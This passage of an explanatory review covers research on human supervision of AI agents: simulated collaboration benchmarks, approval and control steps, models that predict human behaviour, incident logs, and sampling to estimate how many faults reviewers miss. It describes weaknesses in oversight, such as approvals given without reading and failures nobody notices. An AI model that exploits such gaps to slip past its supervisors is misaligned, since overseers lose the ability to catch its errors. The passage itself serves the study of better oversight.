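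The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded when GPT-4.1 was also the agent.

| | AI alone | Equal partners | Person leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (115 tasks) | 39% | 52% | 64% |
| Research (30 tasks) | 13% | 67% | 70% |

More involvement raised the average, but moving from equal partners to a person who leads caused 13 tasks to fail that had succeeded before, while fixing 27 others. In the 13 failures, the simulated person intervened too early or gave redundant or distracting information. The weakest of the five AI models gained almost nothing from a partner, so the value of supervision also depended on whether the agent could use what the person told it.

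The benefit also depended on the kind of help. On tasks with a risky action, Wu and colleagues counted a run as safe if the agent took no protected action without approval. With clarification alone, 51% of runs were safe, with feedback alone, 54%, and with control alone, 100%. The last result is nearly true by definition, because the person gives approval through control. The measure also doesn't capture whether approving the action was wise, so a developer who clicks "approve" without reading would score equally well.

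Wu and colleagues also gave the simulated person three different personalities for each kind of task. The success rate differed by 63 points between the best and worst personalities in bargaining, but by under 7 points in customer service.

Several choices make the size of the benefit uncertain. GPT-4.1 played the person, judged the results, and was one of the agents. Wu and colleagues adapted many tasks so that the person held information the agent needed, which favors partnership. Human reviewers checked a sample of the scenarios, but this could show only that the scenarios were realistic, not that real people would respond as the simulated ones did. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may need less help or make better use of it.

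#### Checking the measures first

Li and Nakahara (2026), in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, used simulation for a more modest purpose, to find out whether their measures work. In their task, an AI agent proposes charts that might show which of several hundred sensors in a semiconductor factory explain faulty products. An analyst accepts, rejects or changes each proposal. They propose five measures:

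- whether the pair beats both the analyst and the agent working alone;
- how many interventions a good result takes;
- whether the analyst accepts good proposals and rejects bad ones;
- whether the agent needs less correction in later sessions;
- the analyst's trust, workload and sense of control, from questionnaires.

They tested the first four on 4,980 sessions with a program in the analyst's place. Since they had set the program's behaviour, they knew what result a good measure should give. For example, as they made the simulated analyst more willing to accept proposals, the measured rate of accepting bad ones rose from 0 to 1. Over five sessions, the number of interventions needed fell from 2.18 to 0.70 when the agent kept the analyst's corrections between sessions, and rose from 1.95 to 2.47 when it did not.

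Li and Nakahara calibrate their measures on behaviour they programmed, much as engineers calibrate a thermometer by trying it at known temperatures. Studies of workload and trust can rarely do this, because nobody knows in advance how much a real person trusts a system. But the calibration covers only the behaviour they thought to program, and they say that it tests the measures and not people.

The analyst and agent together did better than either alone in 34.7% of the combinations of settings, all of them with an analyst who knew little about which sensors mattered. More expert analysts did better alone, partly because the agent's tidy charts looked good enough that the simulated analyst stopped searching early. When Li and Nakahara gave more weight to a chart's readability and scaling in the quality score, the share rose to 67%. As with the developer's two designs, whether working together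 was worthwhile depended partly on the choice of weights.

#### More colleagues, worse results

Benchmarks can also test how to organise supervision. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) tested simulated teams on 38 data-analysis tasks from archaeology. An AI working alone scored 0.71 out of 1. Adding two simulated colleagues, one focused on the data and the other on the research question, lowered the score to 0.63.

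The team then agreed in advance who knew what, which actions needed approval and who would give it, and the score rose to 0.76. The score was only 0.64 when the researchers assigned approvals by type of action, without this discussion. In one failed task, the agent misapplied a colleague's suggestion about how to analyse the data, and nobody had the job of checking.

This suggests that a new approval step may do little unless the approver knows what she is responsible for checking. The evidence is weak. Each average has a standard error of 0.05 or 0.06, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.76 could be chance. The same language model also played every team member, with different instructions, so the colleagues did not bring the knowledge that real specialists would.

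### Models that predict people in general

These tests would be more convincing if the simulated people behaved like real ones. One approach is to train a single model on the results of many psychology experiments. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned an existing language model on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did, and it also worked for some new kinds of task.

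If such a model could predict how supervisors behave, it would supply the human half of the missing model. Designers could use it to predict how a developer would respond to eight agents, or to a month of trouble-free work, without running an experiment. It would not supply a criterion of optimality, because predicting what people will do does not determine which outcome is best.

Critics of Centaur, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, object that it can match people's choices without working as a human mind does. They found that it could recall far longer strings of digits than people normally can. This objection is important for supervision because much of the difficulty comes from limits on memory and attention. A simulated developer who remembers everything in three agents' logs will not lose track of them, as a real developer might.

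Centaur was also trained mostly on data from short tasks that researchers could describe in text, whereas a supervisor's attention may fade over hours and her skills over months. Kulveit and colleagues similarly worry that people simulated with language models probably show too little bias, fatigue, emotion and variety. They would use these simulations for early screening, not to replace real participants.

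The experiment with planted defects could be used to test a general model on supervision. Nine of 12 programmers fixed the Billing defect, and one of 12 fixed the Conflicts defect. A model that predicted rates close to these from the task descriptions alone would be useful to a designer. Predicting laboratory choices well would not be enough if the model rated both defects equally easy to find.

### Learning from real use

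Real supervisors already produce the information that simulations lack. The National Academies' committee recommended an incident repository for every AI system, where users and supervisors record wrong, unusual or unexpected behaviour and analysts review it regularly. It also wanted people to track software updates and changes in the conditions of use, since either can make old records misleading.

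Kulveit and colleagues ask researchers to publish annotated logs of people working with AI, including sessions that failed. The developer could use these logs to estimate how often agents fail and how long failures last, which are the inputs to the checking formula. The logs would also record the signs of fading attention that Mitchell and colleagues propose, such as shorter reviews.

Companies already analyse logs of AI use on a large scale. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Anthropic, an AI company, in which software classed 52% of tasks as helping a person rather than replacing them, up from 47% in 2025. These figures measure how people use AI, not how well they supervise it. Users also choose tasks that they expect the AI to manage, so success rates in such logs may overstate how well it would do on the tasks they avoid.

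The most serious problem is that a repository contains only the failures that somebody noticed. If two teams each receive 100 faulty changes, and a careful team notices 60 while a careless one notices 20, the careless team will report a third as many failures and look safer.

Checking a random sample of accepted work would correct this. Suppose the developer's agents propose 1,000 changes, and she correctly rejects 40 and accepts the other 960. An expert then examines 96 of the accepted changes thoroughly and finds 3 faults. This suggests that she missed about 30 faults among the 960, so she caught 40 of 70, or 57%. But 3 faults in a sample of 96 is compatible with about 6 to 85 missed faults, or a catch rate between about 32% and 87%. A single team would need a much larger sample to narrow this range, which is the best reason for companies to pool their records.

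Companies may be unwilling to publish their mistakes, and logs of a person's decisions are also records of their performance at work. Researchers pooling data would also have to decide which teams are similar enough to combine.

Long field studies with experts could show changes that one session cannot. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which trust in AI tended to fall over time because people had expected too much at first. A study that ended after an hour would have measured only the high initial trust. In the Thai clinics, fieldwork found problems that laboratory tests had not covered. Long field studies are slow, though, and by the time one ends, the participants may be using a different AI.

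### One model or a method for each case

The proposals differ in whether they look for one model that covers all supervision or a method that gives a new answer each time.

| Proposal | What it would supply | Supervisors in the work so far | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated work models | Measures, and a model of each job | Programmed pilots | One method, local answers |
| National Academies' agenda | Methods for design and testing | None, as it is a plan for research | Local answers, because the setting matters |
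| Joint benchmarks | Measures | Language models and a programmed analyst | Shared measures with local weights |
| General behaviour models | A model of the person | A model trained on real people's choices | One model |
| Shared records and field studies | Failure rates and catch rates | Real users | Local answers, which could help to build one model |

The best argument for a single model is that answers specific to one system go out of date. AI agents change every few months, so a company that runs a new trial for each version may never catch up, and it cannot test a system that does not yet exist. The tracking experiments also provide a precedent. Pilots responded differently to each kind of stick, yet pilot and machine together followed the same equation. Supervision may have a similar regularity that researchers will miss if they study each case separately.

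Supporters of this view can also accept that the best allocation varies, because one model can predict different ones for different conditions if it includes the factors that affect the result. In Johnson's flights, the best allocation depended on whether the aircraft received a late clearance or encountered a tailwind, and the same framework predicted both results.

The best argument for local answers is that nobody knows all of these facts. If designers had modelled the eye-disease program before releasing it, they would probably have left out what made it fail in the clinics, because they did not know about it. A trial in a real clinic includes such factors even if nobody can name them. The 63-point gap between simulated personalities in bargaining suggests that the supervisor's manner may be one of these factors. Kulveit and colleagues accept most of this argument. They agree "in spirit"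 with critics who call a single framework for all collaboration overambitious, and they propose to choose and weight the measures for each type of work. For oversight, they would emphasise how many errors people detect and how long people can stay attentive.

Supporters of a general model and supporters of local methods could test their claims in the experiment with open-source software that Kulveit and colleagues propose. Before it starts, supporters of a general model would publish their predictions for all four conditions. Supporters of local methods would run a small trial with, say, ten developers and use it to predict the remaining results. If the general model's predictions were closer, and stayed closer when researchers repeated the experiment with a new agent, companies could skip many trials. If the small trial predicted the results better each time, companies would have good reason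 to keep running their own.
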